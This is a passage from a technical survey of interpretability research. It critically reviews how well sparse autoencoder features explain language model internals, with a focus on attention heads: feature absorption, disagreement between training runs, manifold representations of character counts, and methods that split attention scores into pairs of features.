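Absorption could easily mislead someone explaining attention. Suppose a head attends to any name because its QK matrix reads a "name" direction. If a "Sally" feature has absorbed that direction, the feature list at position 6 of the Aunt Sally prompt contains no "name" feature, and the head seems to attend only to Sally. The features' contributions would still add up to the right attention score, but a researcher would wrongly predict that the head ignores Polly.

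### Training the same dictionary twice

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 features on one MLP layer of Pythia-160M. They used the same text in the same order for both, and only the random starting weights differed. They then matched the features one to one to maximize their average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both gave the same match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for each.

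Two SAEs for a Pythia layer shared only 42% of their features. Two SAEs with about 131,000 features on an MLP in Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even among nine SAEs for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE appeared in none of the others.

Many unmatched features had clear meanings. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and this description predicted its activity well. Such features might suggest that each training run finds a different sample of real features because the model has far more than any dictionary can hold. Paulo and Belrose's finding that larger dictionaries overlap less is evidence against this explanation, since larger dictionaries would cover more of the full set and should overlap more. Longer training did increase the overlap, so part of the disagreement may come from SAEs that weren't trained for long enough.

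SAEs that keep the $k$ largest entries depended more on the starting weights than SAEs trained with the penalty on $\lVert z \rVert_1$. Earlier studies of smaller GPT-2 dictionaries trained with this penalty found that more than 90% of features were shared. These figures are for MLPs and the residual stream, so they may differ for attention outputs.

High agreement between runs wouldn't show that the features are the model's own units, either. The training objective favors absorbing "starts with S" into "short" in every run. Dictionaries can also resemble one another because they start from the same random weights, as all the Gemma Scope SAEs did.

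### Character counts on a curve

A direction with a strength is a natural way to represent whether a text is about pets, but it is less suited to representing a number. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. In one example, the current line has 42 characters and the limit is 50. Counting the space, the word "tin" would bring the line to 46 characters, so the model writes it on the same line. The word "aluminum" would bring the line to 51, so the model starts a new line first.

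The researchers began with a dictionary of 10 million features from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that describes several layers at once. Ten features tracked the number of characters so far. One was active between about 35 and 55 characters and another between about 45 and 65, so two were usually active together.

They then averaged the residual stream after layer 2 for each character count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variance among the averages, which lay along a twisting curve. Sums of the ten features followed the curve closely, with slight kinks. To test whether the model uses the curve, the researchers took the example with 42 characters and replaced the average for that count with the average for another, changing only those six dimensions. This changed whether the model broke the line.

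A curve that bends through six dimensions keeps nearby counts distinguishable, whereas giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. A straight line would be too crude to separate nearby counts, although linear regression predicts the count from the residual stream with an $R^2$ of 0.985. The count is also present at every token, so it doesn't fit the premise that each property is absent at most tokens.

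To calculate how much room is left on the line, the model has to compare the current count $c$ with the line width $w$, which lies on a similar curve. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do this by rotation, which can be illustrated with a circle.

1. Place each count on a circle at two degrees per character, $u(c) = (\cos 2c^\circ, \sin 2c^\circ)$, and place each width on the same circle.
2. Let the query contain $u(c)$ and the key $u(w)$. For a head that should respond when eight characters remain, let the QK matrix rotate by 16 degrees.
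3. The score is then $\cos\big(2^\circ \times (w - c - 8)\big)$, which is largest when $w - c = 8$.
4. Other heads use other offsets, and together they give a precise estimate of the remaining space.

Now describe the same head with a list of features. Suppose the dictionary has count features centred at 30, 40 and 50 and width features centred at 38, 48 and 58. The list then contains a score for each pair:

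| | Width 38 | Width 48 | Width 58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count 30 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Count 40 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Count 50 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

Every entry is correct, but the list gives the nine scores separately, although a single angle produces all of them. It also omits the order of the features, so we can't see that the score depends only on the difference between width and count. Ten features on each side would require 100 entries and twenty would require 400, although the head would still perform the same rotation. A count of 35 has no entry of its own, so we would have to combine the entries for its two neighbours.

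Gurnee and colleagues call this extra length a "complexity tax", but they regard the features and the curve as two valid descriptions of the same thing, in which the features are approximate local coordinates along the curve. The ten features also reappeared in dictionaries of other sizes, though some split according to line width. The geometric description is shorter, but it takes researchers a lot of time and works best for a known quantity such as a count. The list of features may be the only description we have of a concept that is hard to write as a function of a few numbers.

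### What later layers read

SAE training doesn't depend on how the rest of the model uses an activation. If activations vary only a little along some direction, leaving it out of the reconstruction adds little to the SAE's training loss, even if a head's QK matrix greatly magnifies that direction. Whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct also contributes to the attention score.

A model may not use a feature that correlates with a label. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) tested the 512 most active features of an SAE for Pythia-70M on labelled film reviews, comparing each feature with a synthetic copy that had no link to the labels. With the false discovery rate held to at most 10%, 129 features passed. The paper treats the others as noise or spurious correlations, but a feature can be real and have nothing to do with the sentiment of film reviews.

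Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, tested use more directly, on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. They first built a *supervised* dictionary from three attributes of each prompt: the indirect object (Mary), the repeated subject (John) and which of the two names comes first. The feature for each attribute value is the average activation over prompts with that value, minus the overall average $\bar a$. An activation is then roughly

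$$a \approx \bar a + u_{\text{object = Mary}} + u_{\text{subject = John}} + u_{\text{order = object first}}$$

To change an attribute, the researchers subtracted one feature and added another. They then checked whether the model gave the same answer as when they inserted the real activation from a prompt with the changed attribute. This was often a poor test for the subject attribute, because the answers mostly agreed even without an edit. For the other attributes, the supervised edits gave the same answer more than 80% of the time. So on this narrow task, three active directions per activation are enough to describe and control the circuit, which supports premises 1 and 2.

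The SAEs did worse. Makelov and colleagues trained some on the task's prompts and others on ordinary web text. For each prompt, a search algorithm chose which SAE features to remove or add without using the features' labels, so the test didn't penalise an SAE for dividing the task in an unfamiliar way. With up to six changes, the task-trained SAEs could edit the order of the names, but could edit the indirect object only slightly. The web-trained SAEs often needed 32 or more changes, and some edits replaced nearly the whole reconstruction. The web-trained SAEs controlled the model about as well as task-trained SAEs whose decoder directions had been frozen at random values.

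That last result is less damaging than it seems, because the SAEs with random directions were trained on the task itself, which gave them an advantage. The researchers also didn't tune their SAEs thoroughly, and they took their three attributes from a circuit that others had already worked out.

Supervised features can also be misleading. In "When Mary and John went to the store", the name that comes first is also the name before "and". A supervised feature for name order would therefore pass these tests even if the model instead represents whether a name comes before or after "and", which Kissane and colleagues' experiments suggest it does.

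The SAEs' failures in head 10.0, one of the name movers, show how the training objective can go wrong. This head's queries contain both names, and removing either one changed the logit difference by about 0.5. Yet the SAEs found clear features for many indirect objects but few subjects, whatever training settings the researchers tried. The supervised features for the indirect objects had slightly larger norms. When the researchers shrank them, the SAEs found more subject features, so a small difference in size had determined which of two equally relevant properties the SAEs represented.

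By contrast, the SAEs split the order of the names, which has only two possible values, into ten or more features. Each was active on a small set of prompts and had no clear meaning. Makelov and colleagues reproduced this splitting in a toy model with two clusters of activations. In that model, a randomly initialised SAE with enough features can reach a lower loss than an SAE with one feature for each cluster, even with unlimited data.

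Many SAE features still matched the known functions of their heads, and removing the most interpretable features from the task-trained SAEs often did much of the damage of removing the whole activation.

### Neurons as a competitor

Researchers turned to SAEs largely because single neurons seemed too polysemantic to interpret. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) question whether MLPs need a learned dictionary. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement, where the model should continue "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". They ranked the model's MLP neurons by attribution, kept the top ones and replaced the activations of the rest with their averages. They defined "faithfulness" as the share of the logit difference between the two verbs that remained, which is narrower than matching the model's actual computation.

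About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness, and averaging out those neurons removed nearly all of the effect. Circuits made of SAE features were no smaller for the same faithfulness. Neurons had looked much worse in earlier comparisons because those used the coordinates of the MLP's *output*, after the second matrix has mixed the neurons. Circuits in those coordinates need to be about 100 times larger. A better attribution method closed the rest of the gap between neurons and SAE features.

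The researchers also used neurons to explain how the instruction-tuned model answers a two-step question, the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They traced 257 neurons, picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, and sorted these into six groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the strength of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. For most of 50 such questions, adjusting one neuron was enough to make the model name the state instead of its capital.

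Two quite different lists of units, similar in length, both preserved the behaviour, so good results with SAE features don't show that the model needs them, at least in MLPs. But the neuron result doesn't transfer to attention, because queries, keys and values have no special axes comparable to neurons. Arora and colleagues' attributions also hold attention patterns fixed, as direct feature attribution does.

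### Replies in defence of dictionaries

Bussmann and colleagues proposed nested dictionaries, usually called Matryoshka SAEs, in 2025 to address the problem of general and specific features. Training requires a small first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation by itself, then a larger part that includes the first, and so on. When the small inner dictionary has no room for a "short" feature, training favors keeping "starts with S" active on the word "short". This should reduce absorption, but the designer still has to choose the size of each part, which affects how general the first features will be.

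In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) start from what an explanation needs. They want a dictionary to be a set of "atomic interpretable units" to which researchers can meaningfully assign parts of a computation. The dictionary should cover all the relevant concepts and match features to concepts one-to-one, with no dead features and few active ones per input. The set of concepts depends on a chosen level of detail. Zhang and Wang make this choice explicit and don't claim that the model determines it.

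They evaluated more than 600 SAEs, focusing on *dominant* features, which account for a large share of the total activation. They gave a language model a description of each feature and had it rank three texts by how strongly they should activate that feature. The model got the full order right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% for the rest, compared with about 17% for guessing. The descriptions therefore worked slightly less well for dominant features, which matter most in an explanation. The gap was somewhat larger for nested dictionaries, at 61.6% against about 65.6%.

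Dominant features also had more near-duplicates. In one SAE for Pythia-160M, a feature for definite articles and a feature for possessives had similar decoder directions, with a cosine of 0.74. The first was active on 316 tokens and the second on 57, but they were active together on only 7. The researchers added each direction to the model's activations at positions where neither feature was active. Both raised the logit of the same test word, by 0.56 and 0.61 on average. For that word at least, the later layers responded in nearly the same way to two directions that the SAE had listed as separate features.

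A dictionary could meet all five criteria and still differ from the parts the model uses. Zhang and Wang describe the criteria as necessary but not sufficient for causal claims.

A more modest defence is that features are useful approximations, without claiming that they are the model's own units. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and choose one that suits the task. Paulo and Belrose see SAE features as one practical way of dividing up activation space. Features have proved useful in practice. Gurnee and colleagues first looked for the line-breaking mechanism with probes and patching alone and made little progress, because they were probing for the wrong quantities. The features led them to the character counts, and they then confirmed the curve by changing average activations. Kissane and colleagues also used SAE features to form hypotheses about long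 prefixes and the word "and", which they then tested.

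## Attention as interactions between input features and output features

Direct feature attribution traces an attention feature back to heads and positions, but it takes the attention weights as given. It also doesn't identify which property of the vector at a position mattered. For example, it can show that position 6 supplied most of a feature's activation, but not what in that position's vector was responsible. We can address both limitations by also writing the vectors that enter the layer in terms of dictionary features. An output feature's activation then depends on which input features are present, where they are, and a set of numbers that we can calculate from the model's weights.

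In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) did this for single heads of GPT-2 small and turned the result into rules, such as "a Canadian city, then later 'speak', makes 'English' more likely". In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had already split attention scores into feature pairs to study particular circuits, and Kamath and colleagues use the same split to explain single prompts. Friedman and colleagues wanted an automatic way to find rules that apply to any text.

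### Putting the input dictionary into a head

Take one head and one query position $i$. An SAE trained on the residual stream gives us the input features:

$$x_j \approx \sum_n f_n(x_j)\, d_n$$

Here $d_n$ is the dictionary direction of input feature $n$, and $f_n(x_j) \ge 0$ is its strength at position $j$. The output features come from a second SAE, trained on the head's result vector $r_i$. Let $u$ be the encoder direction of the output feature we want to explain. If we ignore constants and reconstruction errors, as Friedman and colleagues do, the feature's activation is $g_i = \text{ReLU}(u^\top r_i)$.

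1. The head's result is $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} W_V x_j$, so $u^\top r_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, u^\top W_V x_j$.
2. Replacing $x_j$ with its features gives $u^\top r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} \sum_n f_n(x_j)\, V_n$, where $V_n = u^\top W_V d_n$.
3. The attention score is bilinear, so replacing both of its vectors gives $s_{ij} = \sum_m \sum_n f_m(x_i)\, f_n(x_j)\, S_{mn}$, where $S_{mn} = d_m^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, d_n / \sqrt{d_h}$.

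Together, these steps give

$$g_i = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} \sum_n f_n(x_j)\, V_n\Big), \qquad A_{ij} = \underset{j \le i}{\text{softmax}}\Big(\sum_{m,n} f_m(x_i)\, f_n(x_j)\, S_{mn}\Big)$$

The value score $V_n$ measures how strongly input feature $n$, at an attended position, raises or lowers the output feature. The feature-pair score $S_{mn}$ is the amount that feature $m$ at the query position and feature $n$ at the key position jointly add to the attention score, per unit of each. Only the feature strengths $f$ depend on the text. Each output feature has its own value scores, but all the output features of a head share the same feature-pair scores.

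The constants we ignored can affect attention. GPT-2 adds a fixed vector, or bias, to every query and every key. A term that depends only on the query position adds the same amount to every score, so the softmax cancels it. But a term that combines a constant in the query with a feature in the key varies across key positions, so it can attract attention to that feature whatever the current token is. Ge and colleagues found a head in layer 1 of GPT-2 small that attends to "[" and "]" regardless of the current token, mainly because of such a constant, which a list of feature pairs would leave out.

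### From scores to rules

The attention weights sum to one, so the quantity inside the ReLU is a weighted average of the values $v_j = \sum_n f_n(x_j) V_n$ over positions $j$. Positions with higher scores get more weight. Friedman and colleagues derive three types of rule from this.

In a *skip-gram rule*, an input feature $k$ has a positive value score, and a feature $q$ has a high feature-pair score with $k$. When $k$ appears in the text and $q$ appears later, the head attends from $q$ back to $k$ and raises the output feature. This is the skip-trigram of one-layer models with features in place of tokens. A single rule can therefore cover "Vancouver", "Toronto" and "Canada" if one feature responds to all three.

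An *absence rule* involves a distractor, a feature $k'$ that also has a high feature-pair score with $q$ but a negative value score. If $k'$ is present, it draws attention away from $k$ and lowers the average. The output feature is then active only if the text contains $k$ but not $k'$.

A *counting rule* applies when both kinds of interaction occur in the same text. Each occurrence of $k$ and $k'$ receives its own share of the attention, so the outcome depends on how many times each occurs.

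### Vancouver against Montreal

Suppose the output feature promotes "English" and the query token is "speak". We'll count only three kinds of token as key positions. The start token has a score of 0 and a value of 0, "Vancouver" has a score of 2 and a value of 1, and "Montreal" has a score of 3 and a value of −1. These invented numbers already include the feature strengths.

With "Vancouver" alone, its weight is $e^2/(e^0 + e^2) = 7.39/8.39 = 0.88$, so the average is also 0.88. The other rows of the table are calculated the same way.

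| Text before "speak" | Weight on start | Weight on Vancouver | Weight on Montreal | Average | Output feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Vancouver | 0.12 | 0.88 | – | 0.88 | active |
| One Vancouver, one Montreal | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.71 | −0.45 | silent |
| Two Vancouvers, one Montreal | 0.03 | 0.41 | 0.56 | −0.15 | silent |
| Three Vancouvers, one Montreal | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.05 | active |

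"Montreal" lowers the average in two ways. It takes attention from "Vancouver", which reduces the average from 0.88 to 0.26, and its own negative value removes another 0.71. A distractor with a value of zero would have only the first effect, so it couldn't make the average negative. It could still keep the feature from activating, because an SAE encoder usually adds a bias before the ReLU. With a bias of −0.5, an average of 0.26 becomes −0.24, which the ReLU sets to zero.

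Friedman and colleagues write the counting rule as a plain comparison, in which the feature is active if there are more Vancouvers than Montreals. With these numbers, two Vancouvers against one Montreal isn't enough. For $a$ Vancouvers and $b$ Montreals, the average is

$$\frac{a\,e^2 - b\,e^3}{1 + a\,e^2 + b\,e^3}$$

This is positive when $a > e\,b$, that is, when "Vancouver" appears more than about 2.7 times as often as "Montreal". The plain comparison is correct only if the two words' scores and values balance exactly.

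A head can also count occurrences of a single word by comparing it with the start token. If the word has a score of −1 and a value of 1, the average is 0.27 for one occurrence, 0.42 for two and 0.52 for three. Friedman and colleagues found a feature like this in the first layer of GPT-2 small. The feature's activation tends to be higher when "games" appears several times. This works only if the score is fairly low. At Vancouver's score of 2, a second occurrence raises the average only from 0.88 to 0.94.

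Ge and colleagues found competition of this kind in the layer-1 bracket head. One output feature is active inside square brackets and more active inside nested ones. A feature for "[" raises its activation, and a feature for "]" lowers it. In the text "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4", the contribution from "[" was about equal to the output feature's whole activation at "1" and at "2". At "3", after the inner bracket had closed, the contribution from "[" was 314% of the activation, so other contributions, chiefly from "]", must have cancelled about two-thirds of it. The head can only roughly compute whether more brackets have opened than closed, because its attention to "[" fades as the text continues. It would compute this exactly if opening and closing brackets had equal scores and opposite values.

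### Finding skip-gram rules in GPT-2 small

To extract rules automatically, Friedman and colleagues trained a separate SAE with 2,048 features on the output of each head in GPT-2 small. For the input features, they used a published residual-stream SAE with 24,576 features. These form about 604 million possible pairs of query and key features for each head, so they narrowed the search in steps.

1. For a given output feature, they chose the 100 key features with the highest value scores.
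2. For each of these, they chose the 100 query features with the highest feature-pair scores, which gave 10,000 candidate pairs.
3. They ranked the candidates by one of two methods and kept the top of the list.

The weight-based method multiplies a pair's feature-pair score by the value score of its key feature, and it requires no text. The gradient-based method uses a small set of training texts. It multiplies each $S_{mn}$ by a mask $\mu_{mn} = 1$ and calculates how fast the output feature changes as the mask changes. Where the output feature is active, differentiating the softmax gives

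$$\frac{\partial g_i}{\partial \mu_{mn}} = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,(v_j - \bar v)\, f_m(x_i)\, f_n(x_j)\, S_{mn}, \qquad \bar v = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

A feature pair ranks highly if it occurs in real text and draws attention to a position whose value is above the current average. Ranking by weights ignores both conditions.

One feature in the first head of layer 0 illustrates the difference. It is active at "then" in sentences such as "If you want to take the risk, then". The top pair by weights is "If" with "then", and this pair explains most of the feature's behaviour. The next key feature is "Both", and its top query features are a word fragment and two features labelled as positions 69 and 81. The test texts were only 64 tokens long, so if those labels are right, the last two pairs could not occur in them. Another feature in the same head is active in texts about cars and needs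 a longer list of pairs. Its key features include "vehicle", "vehicles" and "truck", and its query features include "sober", "cruise" and "seat". The list is still easy to understand because any one of the pairs is enough to activate the feature.

To test the rules, Friedman and colleagues sampled 100 output features per head. For each feature, they collected the texts with the highest activations and an equal number of random texts where the feature was inactive. (The number of each is 100 in the main text but 150 in the appendix.) They predicted that the feature would be active if at least one pair from its list was present with positive scores. Precision is the share of these predictions that were correct, and recall is the share of active cases that were predicted.

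Ranking pairs by gradient gave higher recall with fewer pairs than ranking them by weights, but lower precision. F1 generally improved with more pairs and was worse in later layers, with plotted scores ranging from roughly 0.1 to 0.8. Friedman and colleagues conclude that around 100 skip-gram rules describe a majority of features well.

That seems generous. Half of the test cases were active, so a rule that always predicted "active" would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.67. Friedman and colleagues also counted precision as 1 when a list made no positive predictions, which favors short lists. And the inactive texts were random, so few would have resembled the active ones closely enough for a bad rule to misclassify them, a problem that Friedman and colleagues acknowledge. The results do show that short lists are informative about many early features, but not that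 the lists are close to complete.

The lists also contain no distractors, because step 1 keeps only the key features with the highest value scores, which excludes any that suppress the output feature. Friedman and colleagues had to search for absence rules separately.

### How common distractors are

For each output feature, they took only the single best pair of key feature $k$ and query feature $q$. They then asked whether any other input feature $k'$ met two conditions:

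$$S_{qk'} > S_{qk} \qquad \text{and} \qquad V_{k'} < 0$$

Friedman and colleagues give three different figures for the share of features with a distractor. In the abstract, it is over a fourth of features in the first layer. In the introduction, it is over a third of skip-gram features, apparently in the same layer. In the results section, it is a majority. According to the appendix, distractors become more common in later layers, so a majority across the whole model is compatible with a lower share in the first layer. The first two figures might differ because one is a share of all features and the other is a share of skip-gram features only, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

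All three figures count features for which a suitable $k'$ exists in the weights, but they don't measure how often a distractor suppresses anything. The search had more than 24,000 candidates for $k'$, and one with a slightly negative value score was enough. The scores are per unit of strength, so a distractor that is usually weak may receive less attention than $k$ even though its feature-pair score is higher. A distractor may also never occur in the same text as $k$ and $q$.

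Friedman and colleagues checked this on text. Between 5% and 25% of the examples that contained the skip-gram pattern also contained the distractor, and the output feature was less active on average in the examples with the distractor. They then intervened on features in the first layer. For each distractor, they found the token that activated it most and added one to four copies of that token to the start of texts that contained $k$ and $q$. The output feature's average activation fell as they added more copies.

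This is better evidence than the count, but adding *any* word gives the head something else to attend to. In the Vancouver example, one extra word with a score of 0 and a value of 0 would lower the average from 0.88 to 0.79. It would also shift the position of everything after it. A control would be to add unrelated words and see whether the activation fell by less.

A feature for web addresses shows how a distractor can suppress an output feature. It is usually active at "com" after "://", but not when the address contains "twitter". With "com" as the query feature, "twitter" has a feature-pair score of 0.097 and "://" has 0.079. These scores are per unit of feature strength, so the gap widens when the features are stronger. If all three features had a strength of 10, the attention scores would be 9.7 and 7.9, and "twitter" would get about six times as much attention as "://". The value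 score of "twitter" is only −0.007, compared with 0.119 for "://", so almost all of the suppression comes from drawing attention away from "://" rather than from what the head copies from "twitter".

### What activating examples leave out

The texts that most activate the "English" feature in the worked example would include sentences about people in Vancouver or Toronto. A researcher who labelled the feature from a list of these texts would probably conclude that it responds to Canadian cities followed by "speak", although the list fits "Canadian cities other than Montreal" equally well. Sentences in which "Montreal" wins the competition have an activation of zero, so they never appear on the list.

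The reader needs a text that should activate the feature but doesn't. The feature-pair scores can help the reader find one, because they identify the inputs that compete for the head's attention. Reading more of the active texts wouldn't help much, because most sentences don't mention Montreal anyway and its absence is easy to miss. A random sample of inactive texts would be no better, since very few of them would contain "Vancouver", "Montreal" and "speak" in the right order.

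Friedman and colleagues compare the twitter exception to absorption, a fault that Chanin and colleagues found in SAEs, in which, for example, a "starts with S" feature is inactive on "short". The two exceptions look the same but can have different causes. Absorption comes from the SAE's training, whereas an absence rule comes from competition inside the softmax. To tell them apart, we could check whether the head's attention moves to "twitter" when the word is present. If it doesn't, the SAE is more likely the cause.

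### Scores from weights in larger models

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, similarly object that activating examples show when a feature is active but not what would change without it. They calculated feature-pair scores for Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B from the weights alone, using the SAE features of each layer and the heads of the next layer. Unlike Friedman and colleagues, they included the scaling by $\sqrt{d_h}$ in the formula and applied the model's normalisation to each feature direction.

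They then applied the softmax to each row of the table, as if each feature in the dictionary were a separate position that could receive attention. They called a feature a "query specialist" if it gave more than 95% of this simulated attention to ten key features in at least one head. They called a feature a "key hub" if its top ten query features gave it more than 25% of their attention on average. No real text contains every feature once, so these categories are only predictions about what the features might do.

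To test the predictions, Liu and Deng removed each selected feature on the text where it was most active. As a control, they removed an unselected feature of similar length that was active at the same position. Removing a query specialist changed the relevant attention by a median of 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing its control, depending on the model and layer. For key hubs, the range was 9 to 37 times. So features with extreme scores in the weights do affect attention on real text. Liu and Deng measured the size of the effect but didn't check whether attention moved away from the ten features that the scores had predicted.

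Liu and Deng's results also reveal a weakness in how Friedman and colleagues apply their rules. The average feature-pair scores were negative in almost every layer of Llama but strongly positive in Gemma's middle layers. Liu and Deng point out that the negative scores needn't mean the features in Llama repel attention, because only differences between scores matter. Friedman and colleagues' rules count a pair only if $S_{mn} > 0$, but a pair with a negative score can still draw the most attention to its position if the other positions score even lower.

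The rules can also be hard to put into words. Liu and Deng found that only about a quarter of the features in the Gemma models promoted a coherent set of tokens, such as variants of "freezing". In most layers of these models, the other features had higher feature-pair scores, so the features that matter most to attention may be the hardest to name. In the early layers of Llama, however, features that recognise particular input tokens often had the higher scores. *Attention feature tables in Gemma 2 residual streams*, a short forum study of layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, reports that connections through the QK matrix were generally harder to interpret than those through the OV matrix.

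### Is one feature per token enough?

The derivation is exact except for the constants and errors it leaves out, but the rules simplify it considerably. A rule such as "If … then" names one feature at each position, while the actual score is a sum over every pair of active features. Friedman and colleagues use position as an example. Suppose that "If" and "then" contribute 3 to the score, and that two position features contribute −2 when the words are far apart. The total is 3 for nearby words and 1 for distant ones, so the rule may hold in one sentence and fail in another. Friedman and colleagues don't yet have a readable way to write a rule that depends on such a sum.

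Real examples suggest that several features usually matter. Ge and colleagues studied an output feature that helps GPT-2 small predict the final "M" in "Video in WebM support: Your browser doesn't support HTML5 video in WebM". The strongest input feature, one for the token "M", supplied 35% of the output feature's activation. Another seven, which identified either the same token or a single capital letter, supplied 33%. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) similarly traces one instance of attention between two positions to several features on the key side, including some for "large" and some for "opposite".

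Naming only one feature at a position does little harm when the features there are near-duplicates, because we could group all the "M" features together and keep the rule. Naming only one is worse when the features represent different properties, such as "large" and "opposite", because the head may need both.

### When the score and the value come from different features

The extraction method also assumes that the same feature attracts attention and raises the output. This is true for "Vancouver" but not for induction. In the Aunt Sally prompt, the record at position 6 of the preceding "Aunt" determines the attention score, while "Sally" itself determines the value.

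In the WebM example, Ge and colleagues found that the "M" features supplied the value, but the largest contributions to the attention score came from pairs of a "Web" feature at the query position and a "preceded by 'Web'" feature at the key position. Friedman and colleagues' search would start from the "M" features, because they have the highest value scores, and then look for query features that match "M". It would probably miss the pairs that contribute most to the attention score.

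A rule for induction needs three features: one at the query position, one that matches it at the key position, and one that the head copies from the key position. With 24,576 input features, there are about 15 trillion possible triples. We could separately list the best feature pairs for the score and the best features for the value, then check which of them occur at the same position. Friedman and colleagues recognise the problem and leave the solution to future work. The problem probably accounts for some of the poor results in later layers, since induction heads need the output of a previous-token head in an earlier layer. Friedman and colleagues suggest that limits of the input dictionary may be to blame.

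### Learning the two dictionaries together

The input dictionary was trained to reconstruct the residual stream, but a head reads only part of it. The contrasting pairs that Lee and colleagues used avoid this problem, but only for properties chosen in advance. *Decomposing the QK circuit with bilinear sparse dictionary* tries to learn a dictionary for the QK circuit itself. The researchers also briefly trained ordinary dictionaries on a head's own vectors, and needed about 16,000 features to reproduce the attention pattern comparably well. They took this as a sign that much of the variation in those vectors is inherited from the residual stream and has no effect on attention, though they hadn't tuned these dictionaries carefully.

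If that is right, many features in a general-purpose dictionary represent distinctions that the head ignores, and the dictionary may merge some distinctions that the head uses. Friedman and colleagues propose learning the input and output features jointly, with an added penalty that favours shorter rules or rules of the three types. They say they could adapt early work by Jermyn and colleagues on multitoken transcoders, which learn sparse units for a whole attention layer.

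Joint training should produce shorter lists, but it could also make them misleading, for the same reason that a sparsity penalty leads to absorption. Suppose the model has separate features for Canadian cities and for Montreal, and the two compete in the softmax. A penalty on rule length would favor a dictionary with a single feature for "Canadian city other than Montreal", because this replaces two rules with one. The new rule would predict the output correctly for any text that mentions only one city. But for a text that mentions both Vancouver and Montreal, it would predict "English" when that feature is inactive. Tests of a jointly trained dictionary would therefore have to include texts where features compete, which are rare in random samples.

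## Explaining where a head looks with pairs of features

A rule such as "a Canadian city, then later 'speak'" has to hold for any text. Explaining a single prompt is easier, because we know which features are active and only have to find the ones that produced the score. Kamath and colleagues did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku to fill a gap in attribution graphs. An attribution graph traces an output back through a model's active features, with edges that measure how much each feature contributed to a later one. The group's earlier graphs held the attention patterns fixed and added up the contributions of all the heads, so the edge from "Sally" to the output didn't show which heads had carried the information or why they had attended to "Sally".

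### Splitting one score

The method, called QK attribution, begins with an SAE for the residual stream. At the query position, the vector $x_i$ is the sum of a feature part $f_i$ (each active feature's direction times its strength), a constant $c$ and the reconstruction error $\varepsilon_i$. The key side has the same three parts. Because the score is bilinear, we can multiply them out:

$$\sqrt{d_h}\; s_{ij} = (f_i + c + \varepsilon_i)^\top\, W_{QK}\, (f_j + c' + \varepsilon_j)$$

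This gives nine groups of terms. The group $f_i^\top W_{QK} f_j$ splits into one term for each pair of active features. Each of these terms is the pair's feature-pair score multiplied by the strengths of both features. All the terms add up exactly to the attention score. Kamath and colleagues list the terms by size, next to a description of each feature. If the model normalises the stream before the head reads it, they first apply a linear approximation of that step to the feature directions.

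The constants $c$ and $c'$ can differ because some heads add their own biases to queries and keys. The technical note *Handling Bias and RoPE in QK Attention with a Unified Geometric View* shows how to move such a bias into the residual stream. We find a vector that $W_Q$ maps to the query bias and add it to $x_i$, then do the same for the keys with $W_K$. This requires $W_Q$ and $W_K$ to be numerically well behaved. According to the note, they are in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B.

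The three groups that pair something in the query with the constant $c'$ are the same at every key position, so they cancel in the softmax and have no effect on attention, even if one of them is the largest term on the list.

Errors matter more here than in a single reconstruction. Suppose the features carry 90% of the vector on each side, the error on each side points in the same direction as the feature part, and we leave out the constants. Feature–feature terms then make up only $0.9 \times 0.9 = 81\%$ of the score, while feature–error terms make up 18% and error–error terms 1%. The real share depends on the direction of the errors. If the QK matrix magnifies that direction, the list of feature pairs may miss most of the score, and if the matrix maps it to zero, the list misses nothing.

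### Finding the heads that matter

In a fourteen-token prompt, each head has 105 pairs of query and key positions, most of which are irrelevant to the output. Kamath and colleagues choose among them by working out how much each head contributed to each edge of the graph.

Their earlier graphs made this difficult. Two transcoder features can be many layers apart, and at each attention layer in between, information can either stay in the residual stream or pass through one of the heads. With $H$ heads per layer and $L$ attention layers in between, there are $(H+1)^L$ routes, even before counting the positions a route could pass through. GPT-2 small has 12 heads per layer, so there are 13 routes through one layer, 169 through two and about 4.8 million through six.

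The solution is to put features at every layer, so that no edge crosses more than one attention layer. The researchers tried three ways of doing this:

1. They replaced attention layers with multitoken transcoders, whose features each use a mixture of one layer's heads.
2. They trained SAEs on the output of each attention layer and added those features to the transcoder graph.
3. They trained SAEs on the residual stream at every layer and used slopes to measure how the features in one layer affect those in the next.

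They chose the residual-stream SAEs because, with the other two methods, errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graphs. But this choice puts the model's real MLPs, which aren't linear, back into the graph. Ge and colleagues point out that the weight of a connection between transcoder features stays the same across inputs, which makes it reasonable to expect the same connection on other texts. A slope through an MLP, by contrast, describes only the MLP's response near the current activation, so the edge may hold for just one prompt or be impossible to interpret.

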